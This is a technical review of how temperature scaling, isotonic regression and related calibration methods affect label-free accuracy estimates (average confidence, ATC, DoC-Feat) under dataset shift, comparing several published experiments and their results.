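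Underconfidence also occurs outside ImageNet. According to Bahi, graph networks are often underconfident on data like their training data. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026), two chest X-ray classifiers had fitted temperatures between 0.746 and 0.820.

Temperature scaling can choose a temperature below 1 even when the model isn't underconfident. If the model gets every validation example right, raising its confidence always improves the fit, so the best temperature is zero and average confidence becomes 100% on any target dataset. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the validation set may just have been too small to contain a mistake, in which case scaling makes the model more overconfident.

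### Training choices that lower confidence

Label smoothing is the best-documented cause. In ordinary training, the label for a picture of a cat assigns a probability of 1 to cat and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability and spreads it evenly over all classes. With a share of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the label gives cat 0.9001. Training loss is therefore lowest when the network is about 90% confident, even on pictures it almost never gets wrong.

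Minderer and colleagues suspect this happened to EfficientNet-NoisyStudent because it was the only family in their comparison trained with label smoothing. They trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of smoothing and found that smoothing lowered confidence. ResNets behaved similarly. This is good evidence that label smoothing can cause underconfidence, though it doesn't rule out other causes in the NoisyStudent networks.

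Some kinds of data augmentation work in much the same way. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Few training labels then assign full probability to one class. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that both mixup and label smoothing generally improved calibration by reducing overconfidence. Whether they make a network underconfident depends on how overconfident it would otherwise have been.

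Ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks, can lower confidence further. The largest probability in the average is never higher than the average of the networks' largest probabilities, and it is lower when the networks disagree about the class. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that adding mixup to ensembles consistently worsened calibration across three ways of building them. Each technique lowered confidence, and together they made the model underconfident. Combining ensembles with label smoothing had the same result.

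The cause is less clear for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, large amounts of training data, augmentation and regularisation as possible reasons, but did not run experiments to separate them. They found that architecture alone is unlikely to explain how these networks behave under shift. After they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error rose along with classification error on corrupted images, as it does for older networks.

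### How large the shift has to be

The worked example predicts that, for an underconfident model, temperature scaling should help under a mild shift and hurt under a strong one. Hekler and colleagues found roughly this for EVA on ImageNet-C, when they fitted the temperature on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it at each of the five levels of corruption. Scaling helped at the mildest levels but raised the ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. For ConvNeXt, scaling greatly reduced the calibration error on ImageNet-V2 and increased it only on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

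ConvNeXt probably illustrates the case where $T^*$ is between the fitted temperature and 1. Hekler and colleagues report that it stayed underconfident even under severe shift, which puts $T^*$ below 1. If scaling still made things worse, the fitted temperature must have been too low for this target. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer in the same study benefited from scaling on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, as we would expect of overconfident models.

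These results report ECE, which can stay high near $T^*$ even though average confidence there nearly matches accuracy. So EVA's results show that the mechanism operates, but they don't give the exact level of corruption at which raw average confidence would become a better estimate of accuracy than temperature-scaled confidence.

Bahi's experiment, which added noise to the features of real graphs, is closer to the worked example and also uses ECE. On the roman-empire dataset, the model was 7 points underconfident before the noise and 57 points overconfident at the highest noise level. (This contradicts the paper's statement that the gap never changes sign.) At one fixed noise level, the source-fitted temperature raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.206. On another dataset, minesweeper, the model was already 7 points overconfident before the noise, and the source-fitted temperature lowered the ECE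 from 0.123 to 0.072.

Bahi also fitted a temperature on the target labels, which a real user wouldn't have. This lowered the ECE to 0.022 on roman-empire and 0.020 on minesweeper. A single temperature was enough to calibrate both models quite well, so scaling failed on roman-empire because the temperature fitted on the source data was wrong for the target data.

Whether temperature scaling helps or hurts can also depend on the measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for Earth-observation models on clean images and tested them under increasing cloud. Scaling made the ECE worse by the fourth severity level but still improved the NLL at the fifth. At the third level, scaling barely changed one model's very large ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

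Developers can use label smoothing to make a model somewhat underconfident in preparation for a shift. Among the raw EfficientNet-B4 networks that Minderer and colleagues trained, those with label smoothing had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C. But the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption, which a developer would have to know in advance. After every network was temperature-scaled on ordinary photographs, the one trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at all severities. Minderer and colleagues therefore recommend training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards.

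Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report a similar trade-off on more realistic shifts, such as changes of hospital scanner. They trained 420 models on eight classification tasks. Label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, which favours spread-out probabilities, gave the best-calibrated raw confidences under shift. However, improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the source data. An offset would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that an offset was responsible in every task.

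Another option is to forbid temperatures below 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest this for validation sets that are too small, since a scaled model can then never be more confident than the original. It would also prevent the kind of harm described here, but it would leave an underconfident model uncorrected when the shift is mild. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt's ECE would stay at 0.094 instead of falling to 0.016.

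Underconfidence is probably not the main reason for the 2021 result, since the success of DoC-Feat suggests that Guillory and colleagues' networks were mostly overconfident on the source data.

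## The 2022 experiments in which temperature scaling helped

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), a method for estimating accuracy without target labels, and compared it with average confidence and several other methods. They ran nearly every method with and without temperature scaling and reported both errors. Scaling reduced the error of average confidence on every shift they tried.

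### The networks and the shifts

Garg and colleagues used thirteen source datasets, while the 2021 experiment used only ImageNet. Four contain ordinary photographs: ImageNet, a subset of it with 200 classes, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four more come from BREEDS, a benchmark that merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones. For example, a network might learn the class "dog" from terriers and spaniels, and have to classify either new photographs of those breeds or breeds missing from its training data. Another four come from WILDS, which collects shifts that occur in practice. These cover satellite images from later years (FMoW), microscope images of cells from new experiments (RxRx1), product reviews by new customers (Amazon), and online comments that mention particular groups of people (CivilComments). The last is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

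The main image results come from a DenseNet-121, and a second table repeats most of them with ResNets. The experimenters used DistilBERT, a small language model, for text and a simple four-layer network for the digits. Each result is an average over four training runs. They fitted one temperature per network on held-out source data, and in this comparison they used target labels only to measure the errors.

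### Average confidence before and after scaling

The table shows the mean error of average confidence in percentage points for eight of the twenty combinations of source data and shift.

| Source data | Target data | Raw | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 and sketches | 18.13 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet | corrupted photographs | 24.62 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | newly collected photographs | 9.88 | 6.89 |
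| FMoW | satellite images from later years | 33.53 | 12.84 |
| Amazon | reviews by new customers | 8.01 | 2.38 |
| ENTITY-30 (BREEDS) | same kinds of object | 28.82 | 14.30 |
| ENTITY-30 (BREEDS) | new kinds of object | 44.02 | 26.27 |
| NONLIVING-26 (BREEDS) | new kinds of object | 41.66 | 29.87 |

Temperature scaling reduced the error in all twenty rows of the full table, by between 27% and 70%, and in all seventeen rows for the ResNets. The rows are not fully independent, because all shifts from the same source dataset share one temperature. If that temperature is above 1, it lowers average confidence on all of them. The twenty rows therefore amount to thirteen cases, one per source dataset.

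After temperature scaling, the estimates were still off by more than 10 points in fourteen of the twenty rows. The four worst overestimated the model's accuracy by 22 to 30 points, all on BREEDS targets with new kinds of object.

The FMoW figure of 12.84 is less reliable than the others because its standard deviation over the four runs is 12.06. Three runs with errors of about 6 points and one of about 34 would give this mean and standard deviation. Since 34 is close to the raw error, the temperature fit may have failed in one run. The ResNet's error on the same data fell from 34.64 to 5.03, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so scaling probably works better on these images than the 12.84 suggests.

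### Scaling removed more than the source gap

Garg and colleagues don't report the temperatures or any calibration errors. But they tested DoC-Feat (which they call DOC), the 2021 method that subtracts the source gap from average confidence. As in the 2021 experiment, the mean source gap must be at least the difference between DOC's error and the error of raw average confidence.

On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the DenseNet's errors were 24.6 points with raw average confidence and 13.6 with DoC-Feat, so its source gap was at least 11 points. The ResNet's source gap was at least 14. On the satellite images, the errors were 33.5 and 5.9, so the source gap was at least 27 points. Most of the 33.5-point error was therefore present on the source data, where the owner had labels and could have found it. On ENTITY-30 with new kinds of object, the errors were 44.0 and 36.8. Most of the overconfidence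 there probably came from the shift, which helps explain why so much of it remained after scaling.

In the previous section's worked example, scaling removed exactly the source gap and left whatever the shift had added, as DoC-Feat does. On real data, average confidence after scaling had a smaller error than DoC-Feat on raw confidences in nineteen of the twenty rows. The exception was FMoW, which had one odd run. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error was 8.5 points for scaled average confidence and 13.6 points for DoC-Feat.

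Temperature scaling probably helped because a temperature above 1 lowers moderate confidences more than very high ones. With two classes and a temperature of 1.5, a confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.96, while 0.80 falls to 0.72. Shifted data usually contain more moderate confidences than the source data, so average confidence falls further on the target than on the source. Scaling therefore removes some of the overconfidence that the shift adds, even though fitting the temperature used no target data.

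This makes the 2021 result harder to understand, because there DoC-Feat beat raw average confidence on natural shifts and temperature scaling did not.

### How Average Thresholded Confidence works

ATC uses the order of the confidences, not their exact values. It first gives each prediction a score, which is highest when one class has nearly all the probability. Garg and colleagues tried two scores. One was the confidence itself, and the other was negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.

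The next step is to find a confidence threshold such that the share of labelled source predictions above it equals the source accuracy. The estimated accuracy on the target is the share of target predictions above the same threshold. Here is an invented example with ten source and ten target predictions, each set sorted by confidence.

| Source confidence | Source prediction correct? | Target confidence |
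|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.93 |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.85 |
| 0.92 | no | 0.78 |
| 0.88 | yes | 0.74 |
| 0.83 | yes | 0.71 |
| 0.79 | no | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | no | 0.52 |

Seven of the ten source predictions are correct, so seven must have confidence above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.79 and 0.83 works, such as 0.80. Four target predictions are above 0.80, so ATC estimates the target accuracy at 40%. Average confidence on the target is 76%, so DoC-Feat would subtract the source gap of 16 points and estimate 60%.

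The threshold does not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. In the example, one wrong source prediction is above it (0.92) and one correct prediction is below it (0.70), and these two mistakes cancel. ATC estimates accuracy on the target correctly if the two kinds of mistake are equally common there too.

Garg and colleagues work out a simple case in which this holds. A classifier relies on two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that only tends to accompany it. The classifier errs only on inputs where the second feature is misleading. If the shift only makes such inputs more or less common, the threshold found on the source remains correct, and ATC converges to the true accuracy. But if the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values on the target, ATC overestimates the accuracy. ATC therefore also depends on an assumption about the shift, though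 a different one from the assumption behind average confidence.

The assumption held fairly well in the experiments. On the natural ImageNet shifts, the entropy version of ATC had an error of 2.06 points with raw confidences and 0.80 after scaling, while average confidence had an error of 6.02 after scaling. The entropy version did much worse on BREEDS targets with new kinds of object, with errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points even after scaling. ATC is still in use, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists it among the ways to estimate target accuracy before choosing a temperature for the target.

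### Why temperature sometimes cannot change ATC

Temperature scaling has no effect on ATC when a model has only two classes, because confidence then depends only on the difference between the two logits. Dividing every difference by the same number leaves the predictions in the same order of confidence, so the threshold moves with the scores and the same predictions stay above it.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues prove in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that two scores give the same ATC estimate if they rank all predictions in the same order. They also show that confidence, negative entropy and several other common scores rank predictions identically when there are two classes. CivilComments has two classes, toxic and non-toxic. On this dataset, temperature scaling lowered the error of average confidence from 16.76 points to 11.03, while ATC's error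 was 7.14 with either confidence or negative entropy, both before and after scaling.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose one input has logits of 3, 2 and −5, and another has logits of 1.8, 0 and 0. Their raw confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.62 and 0.55, so the first input now ranks higher. The second input loses more confidence because the higher temperature shifts probability to both of its other classes, while the first input has only one other plausible class. The new ranking can put different inputs above the threshold and so change the estimate.

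### The exceptions

Garg and colleagues write that they saw "substantial improvements in MAE for all methods" with temperature scaling. Average confidence improved in every row. ATC based on confidence and a method that reweights the source errors to match the target's mix of confidences also improved, except for ATC on CivilComments, though some of these two methods' gains were tiny. DoC-Feat improved in every row but one, where its error stayed at 5.98 points. Temperature scaling could not affect a method that compares the predictions of two separately trained networks, because it doesn't change the predicted classes.

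The entropy version of ATC is the real exception. Its error rose after temperature scaling in six rows of the main table. Five of the increases were 0.4 points or less, which could easily be noise from the four training runs. The sixth, from 2.61 to 4.89 on corrupted ImageNet photographs, is too large to dismiss, since the standard deviations were 0.33 and 0.83. The ResNet's error also rose, from 2.12 to 5.06. On the natural ImageNet shifts the same temperatures reduced the error, so they changed which inputs were above the threshold in a way that improved the estimates for one kind of shift and worsened them for the other. Garg and colleagues do not explain this, and they leave the effect of calibration on ATC with many classes to future work.

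This exception matters when choosing a score for ATC, but it does not affect the argument about average confidence. Maaz and colleagues compared six scores on classifiers of tweets and banking queries, found only small differences, and recommended plain confidence.

### Later measurements

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) soon ran the same comparison with different models in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*. They tested average confidence before and after scaling on data where some classes are much rarer than others. They chose the temperature that makes average confidence match accuracy on the validation set, rather than the one that minimises the negative log-likelihood. The errors below are in percentage points.

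| Task | Target data | Raw | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes | corruptions | 31.3 | 5.7 |
| Skin lesions | corruptions | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Skin lesions | images from other institutions | 20.1 | 12.1 |
| Outlining brain lesions | altered scans | 35.6 | 9.7 |
| Outlining the prostate | altered scans | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| Outlining the prostate | scans from other institutions | 18.7 | 9.2 |

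Scaling helped in all six tests. The last three concern the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's rather than accuracy, so the benefit is not limited to classification. For skin lesions and the prostate, the estimates were worse on data from other institutions than on artificially altered data. Garg and colleagues had found the reverse on ImageNet, where the estimates were worse on the corrupted photographs.

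For ATC, however, Li and colleagues found that scaling slightly increased the error in all three classification tests, from 4.6 to 5.3 points, from 3.4 to 4.2 and from 7.1 to 7.3. They used the confidence version of ATC, which scaling had always improved in Garg and colleagues' experiments. The differences are small compared with the variation in the results, so the safest reading is that scaling reliably helps average confidence but may either help or harm ATC.

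*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) repeats the claim that temperature scaling "consistently improves" the estimates of all methods, but it gives errors only after scaling, so its results cannot be used to test that claim. They still show how much the errors depend on the particular network. On natural ImageNet shifts, the accuracy estimates after scaling had an error of 8.5 points for a newly trained ResNet-50, compared with 5.9 for the ResNet in the 2022 experiments. For NONLIVING-26 with new kinds of object, the error was 31.4 points.

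Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, report the direction of the errors as well as their size. They tested networks on eleven image datasets, again only after scaling. Across most of their training methods, average confidence had a mean error of 10.6 points and was too high in about 88% of cases. In those cases, a temperature higher than the fitted one would have brought the estimate closer to the true accuracy on the target data. ATC had a smaller mean error, 6.7 points, but was also too high 70% of the time.

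### Comparing the 2021 and 2022 designs

Both experiments included ImageNet, so their results on it can be compared directly. Where the 2022 column has two figures, the first is for the DenseNet and the second for the ResNet.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet networks | twelve, of varied age and training | DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, four runs each |
| Source data for the temperature | ImageNet validation set | ImageNet validation set |
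| Natural target data | ImageNet-V2, video frames, sketches, renditions | ImageNet-V2, sketches |
| Targets with fewer classes | confidence taken over shared classes only | separate network trained on 200 classes |
| Minimum mean source gap (points) | 3.4 | 11.1 and 14.2 |
| Raw error, natural shifts (points) | 8.7 | 18.1 and 21.7 |
| Scaled error, natural shifts (points) | not printed | 6.0 and 5.9 |

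The 2022 experiments differ most clearly from those of Guillory and colleagues in the raw confidences. On natural shifts, the error of the raw confidences was at least twice as large in 2022, and the source gap may have been more than three times as large. Temperature scaling therefore had far more error to correct.

The way Garg and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks may explain the large source gaps. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with random weights, and trained them on ImageNet for ten more epochs. Under Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence, extra training on the same images could raise confidence further. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 6.28% for a DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, so its source gap was at most 6.3 points, while the retrained DenseNet-121 had a gap of at least 11. The two networks also differ in depth, so this comparison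 does not prove that retraining caused the larger gap.

Greater overconfidence explains why temperature scaling helped so much in 2022, but not why it failed to help in 2021. A mildly overconfident network should get a temperature slightly above 1 and a slightly better accuracy estimate, so something else must also have differed between the 2021 and 2022 experiments.

The treatment of missing classes is the best candidate explanation for why scaling failed in 2021. If Guillory and colleagues did not rescale the probabilities of the shared classes, a temperature above 1 could have raised the estimate for some images. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate network on the 200 classes found in the renditions. For that network, scaling cut the error on ImageNet-V2, sketches and renditions from 22.1 points to 8.6, so artistic images alone do not make scaling fail. The explanation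 for 2021 is still conjecture, because nobody has published the scaled errors for each dataset.

The choice of test sets could also have had a small effect. The 2022 experiments left out the video frames, where scaling could have overshot in 2021, but an overshoot of a few points on one dataset out of six would hardly change the average.

The mix of networks is another possible explanation, since some of the twelve in 2021 may have been underconfident on ImageNet. The 2022 results all suggest that the networks were overconfident, so they give no reason to expect the same benefit for networks that are not. Zhang and colleagues took their chest X-ray temperatures, all below 1, from the CheXpert dataset and applied them to another, MIMIC-CXR. The models became more confident in their wrong predictions in all four settings. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*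 (2026), which deals with large pretrained models whose raw probabilities are nearly uniform, warns that a temperature tuned on source data often fails to transfer.

The 2022 result has much better support than the 2021 result. It is based on reported errors for thirteen source datasets, and Li and colleagues found the same with other models and another way of fitting the temperature. Finding out what happened in 2021 would require rerunning the twelve networks, reporting their temperatures, and computing the scaled estimates with and without rescaling the probabilities of the shared classes.

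## Experiments that measured calibration error alongside the estimate

The 2021 and 2022 studies reached opposite conclusions about temperature scaling, and neither reported how well calibrated its models were. In a July 2024 preprint, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in January 2025, Kivimäki and colleagues pointed out this conflict and suggested that the unreported calibration errors might explain it. They measured calibration error and estimation error in their own experiments.

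They also objected that both earlier studies had calibrated only with temperature scaling and had estimated accuracy on whole datasets with thousands of examples. Someone monitoring a model in use may have only a few hundred new predictions at a time, and an estimator that works on a large dataset can be too noisy on a batch that small.

### What calibration guarantees for a batch

Suppose that a model's confidences are calibrated on the target data. Each prediction is then like the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "correct" with probability equal to the confidence $S_i$. If the tosses are independent, the number of correct predictions $K$ in a batch of $n$ follows a Poisson binomial distribution. This is the ordinary binomial distribution with a separate probability for each toss. Its mean and variance are

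$$E[K] = \sum_i S_i \qquad\qquad \text{Var}[K] = \sum_i S_i(1 - S_i)$$

For a calibrated model, dividing the expected number of correct predictions in a batch by the batch size $n$ gives the average confidence (AC), so AC is an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that AC is also consistent (it converges to the true accuracy) by showing that its variance across batches is at most $1/(4n)$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

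The distribution also shows how far a batch's accuracy is likely to be from AC. For four images with confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, AC is 75%, and the chance of each result is as follows.

| Correct predictions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1% | 3.2% | 21.6% | 46.9% | 28.3% |

If a model makes 500 predictions, half with a confidence of 0.95 and half with 0.65, the expected number correct is 400, and the standard deviation is the square root of 68.75, or about 8.3. The 95% interval runs from 384 to 416 correct, or an accuracy of 76.8% to 83.2%. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, the interval widens to between 73% and 87%. If all 500 predictions had a confidence of 0.80, the standard deviation would be slightly larger, at 8.9, because none of them would be nearly certain.

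Kivimäki and colleagues checked these intervals on simulated data. They drew confidence scores at random and then made each prediction correct with probability equal to its score, which guarantees calibration. Over 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, the 95% intervals contained the batch's accuracy roughly 95% of the time. The intervals used by NannyML, an open-source library for monitoring models, were far too wide. They depend only on the batch size and the labels in reference data, not on the confidences in the batch.

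The new intervals allow for chance but not for miscalibration. If the model in the example were 5 points overconfident on the target, the interval would be centred 5 points too high. More data would make the interval more misleading by narrowing it around the wrong value. With 10,000 predictions, it would extend only 0.7 points either way and would almost certainly miss the true accuracy. The theorem requires the model to be calibrated on the target, and *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method designed to restore that calibration under covariate shift.

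The same simulation included a shift towards lower confidences. AC's estimates stayed correct on average, while Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method from the 2022 study, increasingly underestimated the accuracy. The published settings imply that ATC would estimate about 81% on the fully shifted data, where the true accuracy is about 84%. But AC was almost certain to do better, because the experimenters had generated the right and wrong answers from the confidences. The result is therefore consistent with the mathematics, but it isn't evidence of how often real models stay calibrated.

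### Seven classifiers under a controlled shift

For the main experiments, Kivimäki and colleagues trained real classifiers on synthetic data. Each input was a point in a plane, randomly assigned to one of two classes with probabilities that depended only on its position. Some clusters of points were easy to classify and others were hard. Hard points made up 20% of the source data and 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% of the target data. Since the class probabilities at each position never changed, this was a pure covariate shift.

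In one version, the best boundary between the classes was a straight line, and in the other it was two concentric circles, with one class in the ring between them. As the share of hard points rose, the best possible accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.7% in the linear version and from 92.3% to 87.1% in the non-linear one.

The seven classifiers were logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, and two gradient-boosting methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, which build many small decision trees in sequence. None was a neural network. Each was trained on 100,000 points with default settings.

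The experimenters calibrated the classifiers with isotonic regression instead of temperature scaling. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence with a success rate observed in labelled data, but never gives a higher raw confidence a lower corrected one. Suppose four equally large groups of predictions have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 55%, 75%, 65% and 95% of them are correct, respectively. The second group has a higher success rate than the third, so the method pools the two and gives both their joint rate of 70%. The corrected confidences are 0.55, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95.

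In this example, the correction lowers some confidences and raises others, which temperature scaling cannot do. Isotonic regression can overfit when labelled data are scarce, but Kivimäki and colleagues had 25,000 source points to fit it on. They report similar results with beta calibration.

For every classifier and degree of shift, the estimation error of AC was averaged over 1,000 batches of 500 target points. Calibration reduced the mean error from 2.4 points to 1.3 with the linear boundary and from 6.1 to 4.2 with the non-linear one. Across the 56 combinations of classifier, boundary and shift, the error fell in 33, stayed the same to the nearest tenth of a point in 19, and rose in 4.

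The table shows results in percentage points for the largest shift. The first number in each cell is for raw confidence and the second for calibrated confidence. The calibration error is ECE, measured on the target data.

| Classifier | Linear: calibration error | Linear: error of AC | Non-linear: calibration error | Non-linear: error of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 6.9 → 0.5 | 6.8 → 1.1 | 36.6 → 16.2 | 27.2 → 15.4 |
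| Logistic regression | 4.7 → 0.6 | 3.9 → 1.1 | 32.1 → 27.2 | 28.2 → 26.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.3 → 2.8 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 5.0 → 3.4 | 4.0 → 1.4 |
| SVM | 3.1 → 1.3 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.4 |
| Random forest | 5.7 → 3.0 | 3.5 → 2.9 | 7.8 → 4.1 | 5.7 → 1.5 |
| XGBoost | 0.9 → 0.9 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| LightGBM | 0.6 → 0.6 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 1.2 → 1.1 | 1.1 → 1.1 |

AC's average error could not have fallen below about 1 point here, because even for a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy, the accuracy of a batch of 500 differs from AC by about that much on average by chance. With the linear boundary, the error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 points, so calibration removed most of the error it could have removed.

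The averages for the non-linear boundary are less informative because naive Bayes and logistic regression dominate them. At every degree of shift, the accuracy of both classifiers matches the more common class's share of the data to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Both had apparently learned to put everything in that class. Their accuracy fell with the class's share, from 80% to 52%, while the calibrated confidence of logistic regression stayed near 80%. Calibration on the source data could not prevent this gap, because the model could not distinguish easy cases from hard ones. For the other five classifiers, calibration reduced the mean error from 2.1 percentage points to 1.1, which is about the lowest possible.

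### Where calibration did not help

XGBoost and LightGBM gained nothing because they were already well calibrated. Their raw calibration error was never above 1.2 points, even under the largest shift. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that this may be because the data were simple, since gradient boosting can be badly calibrated when there are many features.

Calibration made the AC estimate for nearest neighbours slightly worse at the largest linear shift. Calibration error fell from 8.3 points to 2.8, but AC's error rose from 2.2 to 2.6. The raw confidences must have been too high for some predictions and too low for others, so most of the errors cancelled in the average. The errors left after calibration were smaller, but nearly all had the same sign, so they no longer cancelled.

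The SVM with the non-linear boundary gave a similar result. At the largest shift, its calibration error fell from 5.2 points to 1.0, while AC's error rose from 1.2 to 1.4. At the next largest shift, AC's error rose from 1.1 to 1.2. A large improvement in calibration can therefore leave the accuracy estimate no better. These increases in AC's error are tiny, and each comes from a single trained model and a single target dataset, so they don't show that calibration generally harms SVMs.

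Calibration raised ATC's mean error on the non-linear data from 8.6 points to 12.6. Isotonic regression gives many predictions the same confidence, as with the two pooled groups above. ATC counts the predictions above a threshold, so its estimate can be far off when a large group of tied predictions falls on one side or the other. Temperature scaling would not have this effect, since with two classes it leaves the ranking unchanged.

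### The correlation with calibration error

Kivimäki and colleagues found that the error of calibrated AC rose almost in proportion to the calibration error on the target. The correlation was 0.98 with the linear boundary and 0.99 with the non-linear one. With raw confidences, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.92, respectively.

Part of this correlation is inevitable, because the error of AC on a dataset cannot exceed the ECE on the same data. A well-calibrated model must therefore have a small estimation error, apart from chance variation in batches. But a badly calibrated model can also have a small estimation error, as nearest neighbours did before calibration. The correlation of 0.58 for raw confidences shows that this upper limit on the error of AC does not by itself make the two errors rise together.

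Calibration on the source probably strengthened the correlation by removing errors that could cancel each other. Once the confidences are right on the source, the remaining errors on the target come from the shift. If the shift makes the model overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, these errors hardly cancel, and the error of AC almost equals the ECE. For example, for calibrated logistic regression at the largest non-linear shift, the error of AC was 26.8 points and the ECE was 27.2 points.

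The correlation of 0.99 also depends heavily on the two classifiers that failed, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Without them, the correlation recomputed from the published results is about 0.75. The other five classifiers had errors between 0.9 and 1.5 points, mostly due to chance, which left little systematic variation to correlate. With the linear boundary, no classifier failed so badly, so the correlation of 0.98 is better evidence of a general pattern.

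### Whether missing calibration errors explain the conflict

The correlation makes it plausible that differences in calibration matter, but Kivimäki and colleagues did not rerun any of the networks from 2021 or 2022, so their explanation for the conflict is still a hypothesis.

The 2022 networks appear to have been more overconfident, so there was more error for temperature scaling to correct, and this accounts for part of the difference. But a smaller calibration error should only reduce the benefit, not turn it into harm.

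Conflicting results could come from the direction of the miscalibration, which expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't record. Under the same shift towards overconfidence, calibration can improve the estimate for an overconfident model and worsen it for an underconfident one, even if both have the same source ECE. To settle such a conflict, researchers would need to report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on both source and target data.

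### When subtracting the source gap works better

Kivimäki and colleagues also compared AC with DoC-Feat, the 2021 method that subtracts the source gap from average confidence. Their condition for DoC-Feat to beat AC, that the shift makes the model even more overconfident or underconfident, is too strict in both the preprint and the journal version. The target gap only has to have the same sign as the source gap and be more than half as large. In their own random forest results with no shift, the gap should not have grown, yet DoC-Feat reduced the error from 2.4 points to 1.1 on the linear data and from 3.2 to 0.9 on the non-linear data.

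Some of the DoC-Feat results look wrong. Without a shift, subtracting the source gap should leave almost no error beyond chance, but the paper reports errors of 8.5 points for naive Bayes and 3.5 for logistic regression with the linear boundary. At every degree of shift, DoC-Feat's error is exactly 4.6 points larger than AC's for naive Bayes and 2.0 points larger for logistic regression. Applying the correction with the wrong sign would produce this pattern.

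The possible mistake affects the ranking of the methods. On the linear data, raw DoC-Feat has a mean error of 3.2 points and raw AC has 2.4. Without those two classifiers, DoC-Feat has the slightly lower error, at 1.4 points against 1.6. After calibration, the source gap is close to zero, so the two methods should give nearly the same estimates. Their mean errors were similar, at 1.6 and 1.3 points on the linear data and 4.3 and 4.2 on the non-linear data. The comparison between raw and calibrated AC does not depend on the DoC-Feat figures.

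### How far the results apply

These experiments are the clearest test of calibration under a pure covariate shift, but their setting differs greatly from that of the original dispute. They used synthetic data with only two features, and no neural networks, images or temperature scaling. The classifiers had tens of thousands of labelled points for calibration, and every kind of point in the target data also occurred in the source data.

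Two of the four researchers worked at NannyML, whose monitoring library estimates accuracy using AC with calibrated confidences. The company therefore had an interest in showing that AC works. However, the code is public, and anyone can generate the data and repeat the tests.

### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy can be a poor measure when one class is rare. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the same group's method to precision (the share of positive predictions that are right), recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) and F1 (a combined measure of the two). It does this by estimating how many true and false positives and negatives a batch contains.

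Suppose a model flags 40 of 100 patients as ill, with an average probability of illness of 0.80, and clears the other 60, whose average probability is 0.10. If these probabilities are calibrated, the expected counts are 32 true positives, 8 false positives, 6 false negatives and 54 true negatives. The estimated precision is 32/40, or 80%, and the estimated recall is 32/38, or about 84%. The estimated accuracy is 86%, the same as the AC estimate. The numbers of true positives and false negatives each follow a Poisson binomial distribution, so the method can also produce intervals for these measures.

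The researchers then used real data, training an XGBoost model on each of eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables that includes medical, educational and census records. They tested the estimates on source and target data in 1,000 batches of 500. The paper calls its errors mean absolute errors, but some are too small for that. For one dataset it reports an error of 0.01 points, although single batches vary by about half a point. The figures are probably absolute values of the mean error, in which positive and negative errors from different batches cancel, so they should not be compared with the figures for the seven classifiers.

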